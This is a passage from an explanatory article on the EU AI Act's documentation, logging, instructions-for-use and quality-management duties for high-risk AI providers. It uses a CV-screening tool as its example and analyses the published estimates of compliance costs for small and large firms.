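# Costs and benefits of detailed documentation and transparency duties for providers of high-risk AI

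## What the rules require providers to write down and disclose

Documentation and transparency duties legally require companies that supply artificial intelligence (AI) to record how they built and tested a system, keep that record for public authorities, and pass part of it on to the organisations that use the system. They apply to "high-risk" AI, meaning systems whose mistakes can deprive somebody of a job or a loan, or harm their health. Most of the debate concerns the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026, EU legislators amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems and ease some of them, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

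The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the reason for such rules on its overview page, *AI Act*. People often cannot find out why an AI system made a particular decision, so it is hard to assess whether the system unfairly disadvantaged someone, for instance in hiring.

### The example: a CV-screening tool

Suppose a small company sells software that scores each application for a vacancy from 0 to 100 and ranks them. Employers subscribe to the software, and their recruiters interview applicants from the top of the list.

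The company is the *provider*, which the Act defines as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. Each employer is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in its professional work. Both definitions appear in *Article 13*, an annotated copy of the law on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The applicants are neither providers nor deployers, and they never receive most of the paperwork.

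The tool is a *high-risk AI system* because of how it is used. Annex III of the Act lists specific uses in eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission's overview page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, forms a separate group of high-risk systems.

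A legislator can regulate the CV tool by requiring a result, such as that recruiters can tell what a score means, and letting the company decide how to achieve it. The legislator can also impose *prescriptive duties*, which list what the company must do and write, such as stating the accuracy, naming the metric and describing the training data. Both sides can check compliance with a prescriptive duty, since an inspector only has to look for missing items. But the company must complete the whole list even when an item is of no use for its product, and recruiters may still not understand the score when the list is complete. A rule that sets only the result avoids this wasted work, but the company may not learn whether it did enough until an authority disagrees. The AI Act uses both kinds of rule, often within one article.

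### The technical documentation

The largest document a provider must write is the technical documentation. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 11*, the provider must draw it up before placing the system on the market and keep it up to date afterwards. It must show that the system complies with the Act. Its readers are the national authorities and the notified bodies, which are outside organisations officially designated to assess products. The employer has no right under this article to see it.

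The minimum contents fall under nine headings, which the European Commission's *Annex IV* reproduces. For the CV tool they would come to roughly the following:

1. A general description: the intended purpose, the version, the software and hardware it needs, its connections to other systems such as the employer's applicant database, the screen the recruiter sees, and the instructions for use.
2. The development process: the design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the ranking optimises for, how much the different parameters matter, where the training CVs came from and how staff labelled and cleaned them, the computing resources, the human oversight measures, cybersecurity, and the tests, including those for potentially discriminatory impacts. The responsible persons must date and sign the test reports.
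3. Functioning and control: the tool's limitations, its expected accuracy overall and for specific groups of people, and the foreseeable sources of risk, discrimination included.
4. An account of why the performance metrics are appropriate. If the company measures success as agreement with the past choices of recruiters, it has to defend that choice here.
5. The risk management system.
6. The changes made to the tool over its lifecycle.
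7. The harmonised standards applied. These are European technical standards which, if a provider follows them, create a presumption that it meets the law.
8. A copy of the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that the system complies.
9. The arrangements for evaluating the tool's performance after sale, including a monitoring plan.

The annex requires information only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", so a company that makes only software can omit the photographs of external features. Most of the writing falls under the second heading, which has eight sub-items and covers decisions that developers may have made months earlier without recording their reasons.

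Under the seventh heading, a provider must list the harmonised standards it has followed or, if it has followed none, describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet each requirement. The length of the file therefore depends partly on whether the European standardisation organisations have finished their work, which the provider does not control.

Providers also depend on suppliers for some of this information. Few small companies train a language model from scratch, and the second heading of the documentation requires providers to describe any pre-trained systems or tools they used from third parties and how they modified them. Article 25, in its July 2026 version, requires the provider and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose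 AI model, meaning one that can serve many different tasks.

If an employer or another firm takes over a system and becomes the provider of a high-risk system itself, the initial provider must give it technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and grant it targeted access for testing. The initial provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

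### Automatic logs

High-risk systems must technically allow the automatic logging of events over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

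The Act gives a detailed list of required log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The CV company's tool must also be traceable, but the company has to work out for itself which events to log. Sensible candidates would be the date, the model version, the vacancy, the score and the recruiter's final decision, since somebody could later use these to reconstruct why an applicant was rejected.

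Logs are useful when an employer notices odd rankings, the provider reviews performance, or an authority investigates a complaint, though nobody routinely reads them in full.

### Instructions for use

The instructions for use are the only substantial document the employer receives. The European Commission's *Article 13*, their legal basis, first requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, the aim is to address the opacity and complexity of certain systems and help deployers fulfil their own obligations.

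The article then turns prescriptive. The instructions must accompany the system, and the information in them must be concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. For a tool with many limitations, "concise" and "complete" pull against each other. The minimum contents include:

- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy, with its metrics, together with robustness and cybersecurity, and any known circumstances that may change them (the CV tool might do worse on scanned documents, or on CVs in a language that was rare in the training data);
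- risks to health, safety or fundamental rights under normal use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, for example by a recruiter who rejects everyone below 50 points unread;
- changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance;
- the human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpreting the output;
- the hardware needed, the expected lifetime and the maintenance;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

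Providers must also include performance for specific groups of people and specifications for the input data in the instructions, but only "when appropriate". They must include information that enables deployers to interpret the output, which is the purpose of the whole article, only "where applicable". The third heading of the technical file covers accuracy for specific groups without this condition. An employer may therefore learn less from the instructions about how well the tool ranks women over fifty than an authority could find in the file.

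The same holds for explanations of individual scores. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The company therefore has to describe an explanation function if one exists, but the list does not require it to build one. People could argue about whether the general test in the first paragraph requires more, and a recruiter who sees only a score of 72 might well think it does.

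The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says in promotional materials and statements, as well as in the instructions and technical documentation. If a provider's brochure offers the CV tool for choosing whom to promote, the provider has to test and document the tool for that use too.

Applicants do not receive the instructions and learn only what the employer tells them. According to Taylor Wessing's law firm summary, *Obligations on deployers*, deployers must inform workers and their representatives before putting a high-risk system into service at the workplace, and must tell people when such a system plays a part in decisions about them.

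### The quality management system and the ten-year archive

Unlike the documents so far, which describe a product, the quality management system describes the company. It consists of written policies, procedures and instructions, and the European Commission's *Article 17* lists thirteen aspects it must cover at a minimum.

Several of these requirements cover engineering procedures for design, development, quality control, testing (before, during and after development) and every operation on data from collection to retention. The provider must also name the technical standards it will apply and, where these do not cover everything, how else it will comply. Other requirements cover risk management, monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents after the sale. The rest are administrative: a strategy for regulatory compliance, communication with authorities and customers, record-keeping,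 resources (including security of supply), and a framework setting out the responsibilities of management and staff.

Some of these requirements are a poor fit for a company with a handful of developers. It has no separate quality department whose procedures it could write down, and the person who designs the ranking may also test it. The amended article requires implementation in proportion to the size of the provider's organisation, but providers must still respect the degree of rigour needed for compliance. A small company therefore has to judge how much shorter its procedures may be. Providers that already run a quality management system under sectoral EU law may add the AI aspects to it, and financial institutions meet most of the duty by following the governance rules of financial services law. A bank that develops its own credit-scoring system therefore starts from a better position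 than the CV company.

Providers must keep their documents for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the provision. This duty covers the technical documentation, the documentation of the quality management system, the declaration of conformity and, where a notified body took part, its decisions and the changes it approved. The provider of a CV tool that first goes on sale in January 2028 would have to keep its documents until January 2038. Many small companies will have replaced the product, or the developers who understood it, well before then.

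### Who checks the file

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most systems in Annex III, no authority reads the file at this point. According to a recital of the European Union's amendment, outside assessment bodies are currently involved only with the biometric systems in that annex. The CV company assesses itself by comparing its technical documentation and its quality management system with the legal requirements. Minimize Regret's *AI Act Article 17* (2024), a practitioner's note, singles out these two criteria. The company then signs the declaration, registers the tool in an EU database and starts selling.

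AI in a product such as a medical device instead goes through the assessment that the product's own law prescribes, which includes the AI requirements. Where that law requires a notified body, this outside assessor checks the AI requirements before the product is sold. But the amendment clarifies that including high-risk AI does not in itself oblige a manufacturer to use an outside assessor if the product law offers another route.

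Thus, people outside the company may not read the CV tool's file for years, if ever. National market surveillance authorities, which supervise products already on sale, can ask for it. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those responsible for non-discrimination, can obtain documentation through these authorities when they need it to fulfil their mandate. Much of the file's value before the sale therefore depends on what the company itself discovers while compiling it.

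The penalties are meant to make up for this. A provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from an authority or notified body can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* shows that the 2026 amendment extended this to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the EU definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise.

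If the CV company has a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine is €60,000 for a breach and €20,000 for false information. For a corporation with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximums are €300 million and €100 million. The lower maximum applies only to false information in replies to authorities and notified bodies. Incorrect instructions to an employer breach the transparency duty itself, so the higher maximum applies. Member states lay down the detailed rules, which may also include warnings and other non-monetary measures. Authorities must weigh the gravity of the case, the size of the company and its cooperation.

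### The timetable, and what is still missing

None of these duties applies yet. The original date for systems in Annex III was 2 August 2026. Since the amendment, the dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems (Annex III) | CV screening, credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products (Annex I) | AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

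Machinery is no longer in the second group. Instead, the Commission is to add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by the same date in August 2028. For products still in the group, the Commission may limit individual duties, including documentation, where the law covering those products already offers equivalent protection.

If a provider such as the CV company starts selling a system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling it without any of the documents described above until it significantly changes the design. A company that rebuilds its ranking model every year would soon lose this exemption, so companies that want to avoid the paperwork have a reason to leave ageing models unchanged. For systems intended for public authorities, such as a ministry's recruitment tool, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

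The legislators justified the delay on the grounds that standards, common specifications and alternative guidance were late, as were the national authorities. According to the amendment, the late standards and the slow creation of national supervision had already made compliance more burdensome than expected.

- **Harmonised standards.** They were still delayed. Without them, providers have to write the detailed descriptions of their own solutions that the seventh heading of Annex IV demands.
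- **The simplified form.** Small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps may supply the technical documentation in simplified form, but only on a template that the Commission had yet to establish. The amended Article 11 sets no deadline for it.
- **Guidelines.** The Commission had planned guidelines on which systems count as high-risk for February 2026, according to the answers that the European Commission gives to frequent questions, yet the July amendment still counted guidance among the things that were late. A template for the monitoring plan is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the CV company has to comply. Guidelines on fitting the Act together with product law are due by 1 August 2027. Those on a simplified quality management system for smaller companies have no date.

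Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guide to the technical file, the *Technical documentation guideline*. The European Commission has adopted *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, but these concern Article 50, which covers matters such as chatbots and artificially generated images, so they do not help the CV company with its instructions for use.

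No provider has had to comply with these duties yet, so the evidence on them comes from forecasts, experiments and experience with comparable rules. Critics argue that the required paperwork costs providers, especially small ones, more than it is worth. Defenders argue that deployers need it to interpret the systems' output and authorities need it to check whether the systems comply.

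## The cost of the paperwork for one AI system

The European Commission commissioned a forecast of what the AI Act would cost companies while it was preparing the law. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated that documentation and information would cost about €8,000 a year for one average AI system, out of about €29,000 for all the requirements they priced. The team came from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. Both supporters and critics of the Act have used the study's figures.

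### The Standard Cost Model

Officials use the Standard Cost Model to price the work that a law causes. The method originated in the Netherlands, and the Commission and nearly all EU member states have since adopted it. An analyst divides each legal duty into small activities, such as reading the rule, collecting data, filling in a form, holding a meeting or correcting an error. The analyst then estimates how long a "normally efficient business" needs for each activity and calculates:

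*cost per year = hours each time × hourly wage × times per year + purchases and extra staff*

The analyst then subtracts from this the business-as-usual factor, the part of the cost that companies would bear even without the law. The analyst leaves out irritation, which the method's users call "hassle costs", because it is hard to express in money.

Renda and colleagues used the German government's version, whose tables give each standard activity a fixed number of minutes at low, medium and high complexity. The analyst only decides which activities a duty requires and how complex they are, without timing anyone at work. This makes the estimates quick to produce and easy to compare, but the minutes look more exact than they are. For instance, they estimated that a provider's duty to give its identity and contact details takes 7 minutes and costs €3.73.

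They used a wage of €32 an hour, the average for the information and communication sector according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. To express the result as a percentage of a typical AI system's development cost, they assumed a cost of €170,000. This was converted from $200,000, the middle of a price range on software firms' websites. The exact amount was secondary to them because they mainly wanted industry experts to judge whether the percentage was plausible. They counted a system that costs twice as much to develop as two units, with twice the compliance cost.

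### From minutes to euros

The team priced five requirements:

| Requirement | Hours of work | Labour at €32 | Purchases and extra staff | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Providing information | 113 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
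| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

Documentation and record-keeping take 2,231 minutes. The largest item, at 875 minutes, is describing how the finished system works, including its limitations, expected accuracy and the oversight it needs. Protecting trade secrets and other confidential information takes 780 minutes, and making the records available on request takes 338. Documenting how the company programmed and trained the system takes 215 minutes, and storing the datasets takes 23. The team included records about the training data under the first requirement to avoid counting them twice.

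At €32 an hour, 2,231 minutes cost €1,190. Companies told the team that somebody with legal knowledge would have to manage the records, so it added 5% of a data officer's working year, or €3,200. The total is €4,390, and the officer accounts for nearly three quarters of it. The officer's rate implies a full-time cost of €64,000 a year, or 2,000 hours at the same average wage of €32.

Providing information takes 6,800 minutes and costs €3,627. Three items take up most of that time: answering queries after the sale (1,800 minutes), describing possible effects on safety and fundamental rights (1,505) and writing the instructions for use (1,500). Stating the system's capabilities and limitations, arguably what a recruiter most needs to know, takes 78 minutes. Here too the team left out work it had already counted elsewhere, such as the tests behind an accuracy figure.

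The two paperwork requirements together cost €8,017 a year. That is about 250 hours, or between six and seven weeks of one person's full-time work, if the data officer's share counts as 100 hours. It is 27% of the €29,277 for all five requirements, a total equal to 17.2% of the cost of the €170,000 reference system. Security tests and data scientists' time cost more than the writing. Abolishing all the paperwork and keeping the other duties would save companies roughly a quarter of the estimated cost, although the split is inexact because the robustness requirement also includes some time for recording test results.

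The €29,277 may not recur every year. Renda and colleagues call it an annual cost, but they compare it with a one-time development cost and say their estimates cover the activities needed "along the lifecycle of an average AI application". If a company paid 17.2% of the development cost every year and sold the same system for five years, it would spend 86% of the development cost on compliance. If most of the work occurs once, at the start, the total is far smaller. The annual figure includes reading a new rule for the first time, which is clearly a one-off task.

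### What companies would do anyway

The €29,277 is the cost for a company that does not yet meet any of the requirements. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply to a critic of the proposal, says that the 17% applies only to firms that meet none of them in their normal business. Most providers, for example, test their product's accuracy because they would otherwise lose customers.

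To estimate how much to deduct, Renda and colleagues assumed that sectors that work more intensively with data are better prepared for the rules. On an index of data intensity updated to 2020, the information technology (IT) sector scored 0.370 and transport 0.042, so they rated transport 11% as prepared as IT. They also assumed that the best-prepared sector could avoid at most half of the compliance cost, which gives savings of 50% for IT firms and 5.6% for transport firms. The average saving across all 17 sectors in 2020 was about 9%.

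The well-known lower figure comes from a further assumption, that the other sectors catch up with IT. The team raised their preparedness slowly at first, by 5% in 2021 and 10% the year after. It then assumed a rise of half in 2023, of three quarters in 2024 and a doubling in 2025, each time from the previous year's level and never above that of IT. By 2025 the average saving reaches 36.37%:

*€29,277 × (1 − 0.3637) = €18,629, or 11% of €170,000*

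However, a firm's data intensity is a poor predictor of how much it documents. A firm can process large amounts of data without ever recording why it chose a particular model. The team gave no measurement to support the 50% ceiling. It also applied the same percentage to all five requirements, although a firm is much more likely to test its software without being required to than to write a file for inspectors.

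Most of the deduction also depends on companies catching up. The team expected them to become familiar with their obligations over time, and it put the largest increases after the year it expected the law to pass. Some of this saving therefore comes from practice in complying with the law rather than from work that firms would do without it. With only the 2020 deduction, the cost would be about €26,500.

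The cost table in the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* uses lower amounts. For each application, it lists compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000 once and €5,000 to €8,000 on a recurring basis, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

Existing practice reduces both the cost and the benefit of the duty. If a provider already writes good instructions, it spends little to comply, but its customers also gain little. The law changes most at companies that don't already do this work, and for them the full €29,277 is the more accurate figure.

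### Doubtful inputs

At a workshop in October 2020, most of the experts told Renda and colleagues that €32 an hour was too low for people who work on AI. The researchers replied that these experts came from richer economies and that an EU average suited an EU estimate. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calls the single wage a "radical simplification", because both AI developers and compliance staff earn well above the average. The EU average is defensible for a total across the Union, but it may be too low for a company in Munich or Amsterdam. The €8,017 is entirely labour, so doubling the wage to €64 an hour would raise it to about €16,000.

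The team listed "changes in system design to enable explainability and transparency" among the consequences of the information requirement but did not estimate their cost. It had found little research on them and thought that only companies could supply a figure. If the CV company had to build a function that tells a recruiter why an applicant scored 72, the programming could cost more than all the writing. The tables also list legal advice without a price. A representative of a start-up association had pointed out that small firms hire outside lawyers more often, but the team left the fees out because they vary widely and fall once a company has adapted.

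The column for answering queries is labelled "per month", but its 1,800 minutes are counted only once in the annual total. If a company spends that time every month, providing information takes 26,600 minutes a year and costs about €14,190 instead of €3,627. The total for all five requirements then rises to about €39,800, or 23% of the reference system's cost. The table may still be correct if the 1,800 minutes are already a yearly sum of 150 minutes a month, or the label may be wrong. The team did adjust for frequency elsewhere, for instance by counting an inspection by the authorities as half an event per year.

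Renda and colleagues worked from the requirements in a 2020 Commission White Paper because the AI Act did not yet exist. Their tables therefore have no separate entry for automatic logs, a risk management system or a plan for monitoring the product after sale, all of which the Act now requires. The tables also include some work that providers no longer have to do. Telling people that an AI system plays a part in decisions about them, which the tables put at 545 minutes, would now be the employer's job.

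The team deliberately did not distinguish between providers and deployers. It assumed a competitive market in which developers just cover their costs and pass compliance costs on through their prices. This approach is convenient for calculating a total for the whole economy, but much less so for a single firm's budget. Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022), a consultancy paper, therefore modelled one provider with 150 employees. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* also analysed the costs enterprise by enterprise, for providers and deployers.

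Renda and colleagues priced the technical file a second time, as part of the conformity assessment. They distinguished between producing the information and turning it into a document that an outsider can check. For the second task, they used a figure from an earlier Commission evaluation, in which the technical file for a laptop took 20 days, or 150 hours. At €32 an hour, this costs €4,800. They divided that amount equally among the five requirements.

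A laptop is very different from a model that ranks people, and the cost varied considerably even among ordinary products. The file for gardening equipment, for example, cost €2,100. An expert from the medical device industry told the team that a small or medium-sized company might spend €10,000 to €30,000 on the file for one product. That estimate included internal tests, which the team had already counted under the five requirements, so it considered €4,800 reasonable for the writing alone. The team halved this amount for products that already need a conformity assessment under another law. A maker of medical devices can reuse parts of its existing file, but the CV company has no file to reuse.

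Apart from the work that now falls on deployers, these doubts mostly suggest a higher cost. The authors called it "almost futile" to estimate one-off costs before the requirements and standards were clear, and CEPS later acknowledged that the true cost of the final Act could be higher or lower.

### Hours measured since then

Few measurements of the hours exist, because no provider has yet had to complete the documentation. The most useful record is *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), which follows the work at a start-up with about ten developers that makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers. The start-up's products are not high-risk, but its managers decided to prepare early. One of the two researchers is also the company's AI governance officer, and so had access that outsiders rarely get but was also part of what the study examined.

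In November 2025, eight employees met for 90 minutes to discuss 14 requirements that the officer had extracted from the Act. The company then carried out three of the resulting tasks within eight weeks:

- **Logging.** Two developers installed an open-source tool that records what the AI does. This took about 32 hours, and a technical problem on the first day nearly made them miss a delivery to a customer.
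- **Architecture diagrams.** The officer interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of how the software components fit together. This took about 8 hours and covered one sub-item of Annex IV.
- **Telling users that they are dealing with AI.** An audit found that the product already did this. Checking and recording it took about 2 hours.

The logging met only part of Article 12, because the tool identified the customer organisation but not the person who had verified a result. The CV company would not have to identify that person, because this requirement applies only to biometric systems.

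At €32 an hour, the logging alone costs €1,024. That is nearly as much as the 37 hours of documentation work in the 2021 estimate, which had no entry for logging. The diagrams took more than twice the 215 minutes that Renda and colleagues allowed for all documents on programming and training. If each of the eight sub-items under the same heading of Annex IV took as long as the diagrams, that heading would need 64 hours. This extrapolation is crude, and the data officer's 100 hours in the 2021 estimate could cover the difference, but it suggests that the smallest entries in the 2021 tables are too low.

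The same start-up shows why a uniform 50% deduction for business as usual works badly. Its developers wanted the logging tool anyway, to trace errors that customers reported, so most or all of the 32 hours were business as usual. They judged the diagrams' value beyond compliance to be "negligible" and worried about keeping them up to date, so they would spend those 8 hours only because of the law. The company already held two international certificates, for information security and AI management, but still lacked a complete technical file. For a firm like this, 50% looks too low for logging and too high for documentation.

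A company that uses somebody else's language model has additional work. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist of questions for the provider of a recruitment system, developed with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. In its example, an outside model helps to extract information from CVs, score applicants and draw up the shortlist. The provider remains responsible for compliance but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. The researchers did not measure the hours of work involved. The 2021 team also noticed this problem but left out providers that buy in an AI component and do not have the training data.

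Vendors quote prices for the whole job. SoftwareSeni's *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB* gives €9,500 to €14,500 for the basic conformity assessment of one high-risk system that the provider can certify itself, such as one for employment screening. SoftwareSeni sells software services, and companies that expect a large bill are more likely to look for help, so this range is weaker evidence than a record of time spent. However, it is close to the first-year cost implied by the 2021 figures.

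### The bill for the CV-screening company

Suppose that the CV company spent €170,000 on developing its tool. The cost of its paperwork then depends heavily on which of the assumptions above it accepts:

| Assumption | Hours per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 estimate with the 50% deduction for IT firms | 125 | €4,000 |
| The 2021 estimate without a deduction | 250 | €8,000 |
| The same, plus 150 hours for the first technical file | 400 | €12,800 |
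| The 2021 estimate at €64 an hour | 250 | €16,000 |
| The 2021 estimate with 30 hours of queries every month | 580 | €18,600 |
| Monthly queries and €64 an hour | 580 | €37,200 |

The figure in the lowest row applies only if half of the paperwork already exists. A software company probably has version histories and test results but is unlikely to have a signed test report or a written justification for its performance metric.

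The highest row is also hard to believe for a small provider. Thirty hours of queries a month is plausible with 100 customers, at 18 minutes each, but a provider with five customers would have to spend six hours on each. Employers also ask questions about software that no law regulates, so the provider would spend part of this time even without the law.

The 400-hour row seems the most realistic for the first year. At a wage of €50 an hour, it comes to about €20,000. The company would spend between 0.6% and 1% of its €2 million turnover on the paperwork. Later years should cost less if the tool stays the same, but a company that rebuilds its ranking model every year has to revise much of the file each time.

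These amounts assume that people write the documents without AI tools. They exclude lawyers, an explanation function and the quality management system, which the 2021 team priced separately and much higher. The cost would not be much lower for a tool that was cheap to develop, because the technical file has the same nine headings, although the 2021 method assumes that an €85,000 tool needs half as much paperwork as a €170,000 one. If the company had saved the money by building on a purchased language model, it would also have to ask the supplier for information it would otherwise have in-house.

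## Fixed costs, small firms and the disputed totals

A quality management system can cost a small provider several times as much as the paperwork for its product, and most of that cost is the same however many AI systems it sells. A large firm can spread the cost over many products, but the CV company has only one. This is the main reason critics and defenders of the AI Act quote such different costs for a small firm, although nearly all of them start from the same 2021 study.

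### What a quality management system costs

Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend between €193,000 and €330,050 to set one up and take one AI product through an outside assessment. After that, it would spend €71,400 a year. The one-off amount has five parts:

| Part | Cost |
|---|---|
| Setting up the quality management system and training staff | €81,700 to €161,700 |
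| Setting up an information security system | €30,000 |
| Audits and product review by outside assessors | €68,100 to €105,150 |
| Documents about the quality management system | €3,200 |
| Documentation of the product | €10,000 to €30,000 |

Documentation makes up €13,200 to €33,200 of this, or 7% to 10%. Most of the total pays for new procedures, data security and outside audits, so quoting all of it as the cost of paperwork is misleading. The yearly cost is harder to split. It includes €9,000 for an annual audit and €62,400 for one full-time employee, at €32 an hour, who both maintains the procedures and updates the technical documentation.

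Most of these numbers come from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips, who estimated for the team what a company with 100 employees would pay to launch one medical device. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the team's workshop thought his estimates were the most realistic. The column headings in the study's table are swapped, so the higher amounts appear under companies that already use a quality management system. Those companies would in fact pay €117,750 to €174,800, mainly for audits and information security.

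The CV company assesses itself, so its one-off cost falls to between €124,900 and €224,900 and its yearly cost to €62,400. It might also do without a separate information security system, which the team included because it expected such systems to become best practice.

### One product or ten

For a provider with several systems, the cost of each one is:

*average cost per system = fixed cost ÷ number of systems + cost specific to each system*

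Renda and colleagues also adjusted the amounts for company size. They treated half of most one-off costs as fixed and scaled the other half with the number of staff, so a company with 20 employees pays 60% of what a company with 100 pays. They treated the full-time employee as a fixed cost for every company.

Suppose that the CV company has 20 employees, and compare it with a firm that has 100 employees and ten high-risk systems. Neither has a quality management system yet, and both assess themselves:

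| | CV company, one system | Larger firm, ten systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of setting up | €68,300 to €116,300 | €114,900 to €194,900 |
| Fixed cost every year | €62,400 | €62,400 |
| Documentation of each system | €6,000 to €18,000 | €10,000 to €30,000 |
| **Average per system, first year** | **€136,700 to €196,700** | **€27,730 to €55,730** |
| **Average per system, later years** | **€62,400** | **€6,240** |

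The CV company pays roughly four to five times as much per system in the first year and ten times as much afterwards. The documentation costs in this table overlap with the paperwork costs in the previous section, so adding them would count some of the work twice.

The ratio in later years depends heavily on the assumption that each firm needs one full-time employee. A company with one product may need only a quarter of an employee's time, especially since the amended Act lets providers scale the quality management system to their size. The CV company would then pay about €90,000 to €150,000 in the first year and €15,600 in later years. A firm with ten AI systems may well need more than one employee. Both corrections narrow the gap, but the small firm still pays more per AI system.

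Renda and colleagues compared the AI rules with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which one consultancy had estimated to cost €330 to €495 per employee. They concluded that the AI rules "would not make investments substantially unprofitable". Yet their own first-year total for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system was €264,400 to €401,450, or about €2,640 to €4,010 per employee, eight times the GDPR estimate. They acknowledged that such a system could act as an entry barrier in lightly regulated industries, and some companies told them they might avoid high-risk products altogether. They expected less effect on companies that had already invested in one, since their next product would cost little extra.

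The European Commission argued nearly the opposite in its impact assessment, saying that most of the fixed costs arise anew for every application, so a company with many applications gains no advantage. This is true of the €6,000 to €7,000 per system that the Commission counted, but only because it left out the quality management system. Even these smaller amounts can matter. Adding up to €7,500 for the conformity assessment brings the total to as much as €14,500. That is 8% of the €174,000 of value added that the Commission gives as the yearly average for a small or medium-sized enterprise, and 21% of the €69,000 it gives for one with fewer than ten employees. The Commission still concluded that the requirements would not create a barrier to entry, though it conceded that they might discourage some small firms at the margin.

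It still included small firms because software is easy to copy, which lets a company with a few employees affect millions of people. The CV company might have only 20 employees but rank every applicant to 100 employers.

### The 40% of profits

The best-known claim about small firms comes from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which Tech Monitor describes as a pro-industry US think tank. According to Mueller's 2021 press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a small business with €10 million in turnover would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product and lose about 40% of its profits. Voss repeated the claim and explained that the business would earn €1 million at a profit margin of 10%.

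CEPS suspected that Mueller had added €330,000 for the first year to €71,400 for annual maintenance, and objected that the original numbers were different. This objection is weak, because the CEPS team had made the same addition in its own study. A Commission official objected more convincingly that the €400,000 applies to a company with 100 employees, whereas Mueller's small business has at most 50. For 50 employees, Renda and colleagues gave €216,000 to €319,000. On Mueller's other assumptions, the business would lose 22% to 32% of its profit in the first year and about 7% in later years.

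For a smaller company, the share of profit can be higher than Mueller claimed. Voss called €10 million the turnover of an average European small or medium-sized enterprise, which is hard to reconcile with an average value added of €174,000. If the CV company makes a 10% profit on its turnover of €2 million, it earns €200,000. A first-year cost of €136,700 to €196,700 would be 68% to 98% of that profit. If the company needs a quarter of an employee instead of a full one, the range is 45% to 75%.

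The official also told Tech Monitor that the maximum would be a "truly exceptional case", because most of the companies concerned already have a quality management system under product safety law. That is plausible for medical devices, but no such law covers recruitment software, so the CV company probably has to build a system from scratch. Mueller replied that if established firms already have these systems, the Act favours them over newcomers, and that the Commission should offer to reimburse the others. His point about newcomers follows from the costs being fixed.

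### How €31 billion came about

Mueller's other number concerns the whole economy. To get from one system to all of Europe, Renda and colleagues divided forecasts of the AI market by the €170,000 cost of their reference system. They then multiplied the resulting number of "AI units" by €29,277 a year. With the higher of two market forecasts, the EU would spend €182 billion on AI from 2021 to 2025, and compliance would cost 17.2% of that:

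*€2.7 bn + €3.8 bn + €5.5 bn + €7.9 bn + €11.4 bn = €31.3 bn*

This series covers every AI system, including those that recommend films or filter spam, and assumes that no company already does any of the required work. Renda and colleagues then narrowed it:

| What the calculation covers | Total for 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, no existing practice | €31.3 billion |
| All AI systems, after business as usual | €24.2 billion |
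| The 10% assumed to be high-risk, no existing practice | €3.1 billion |
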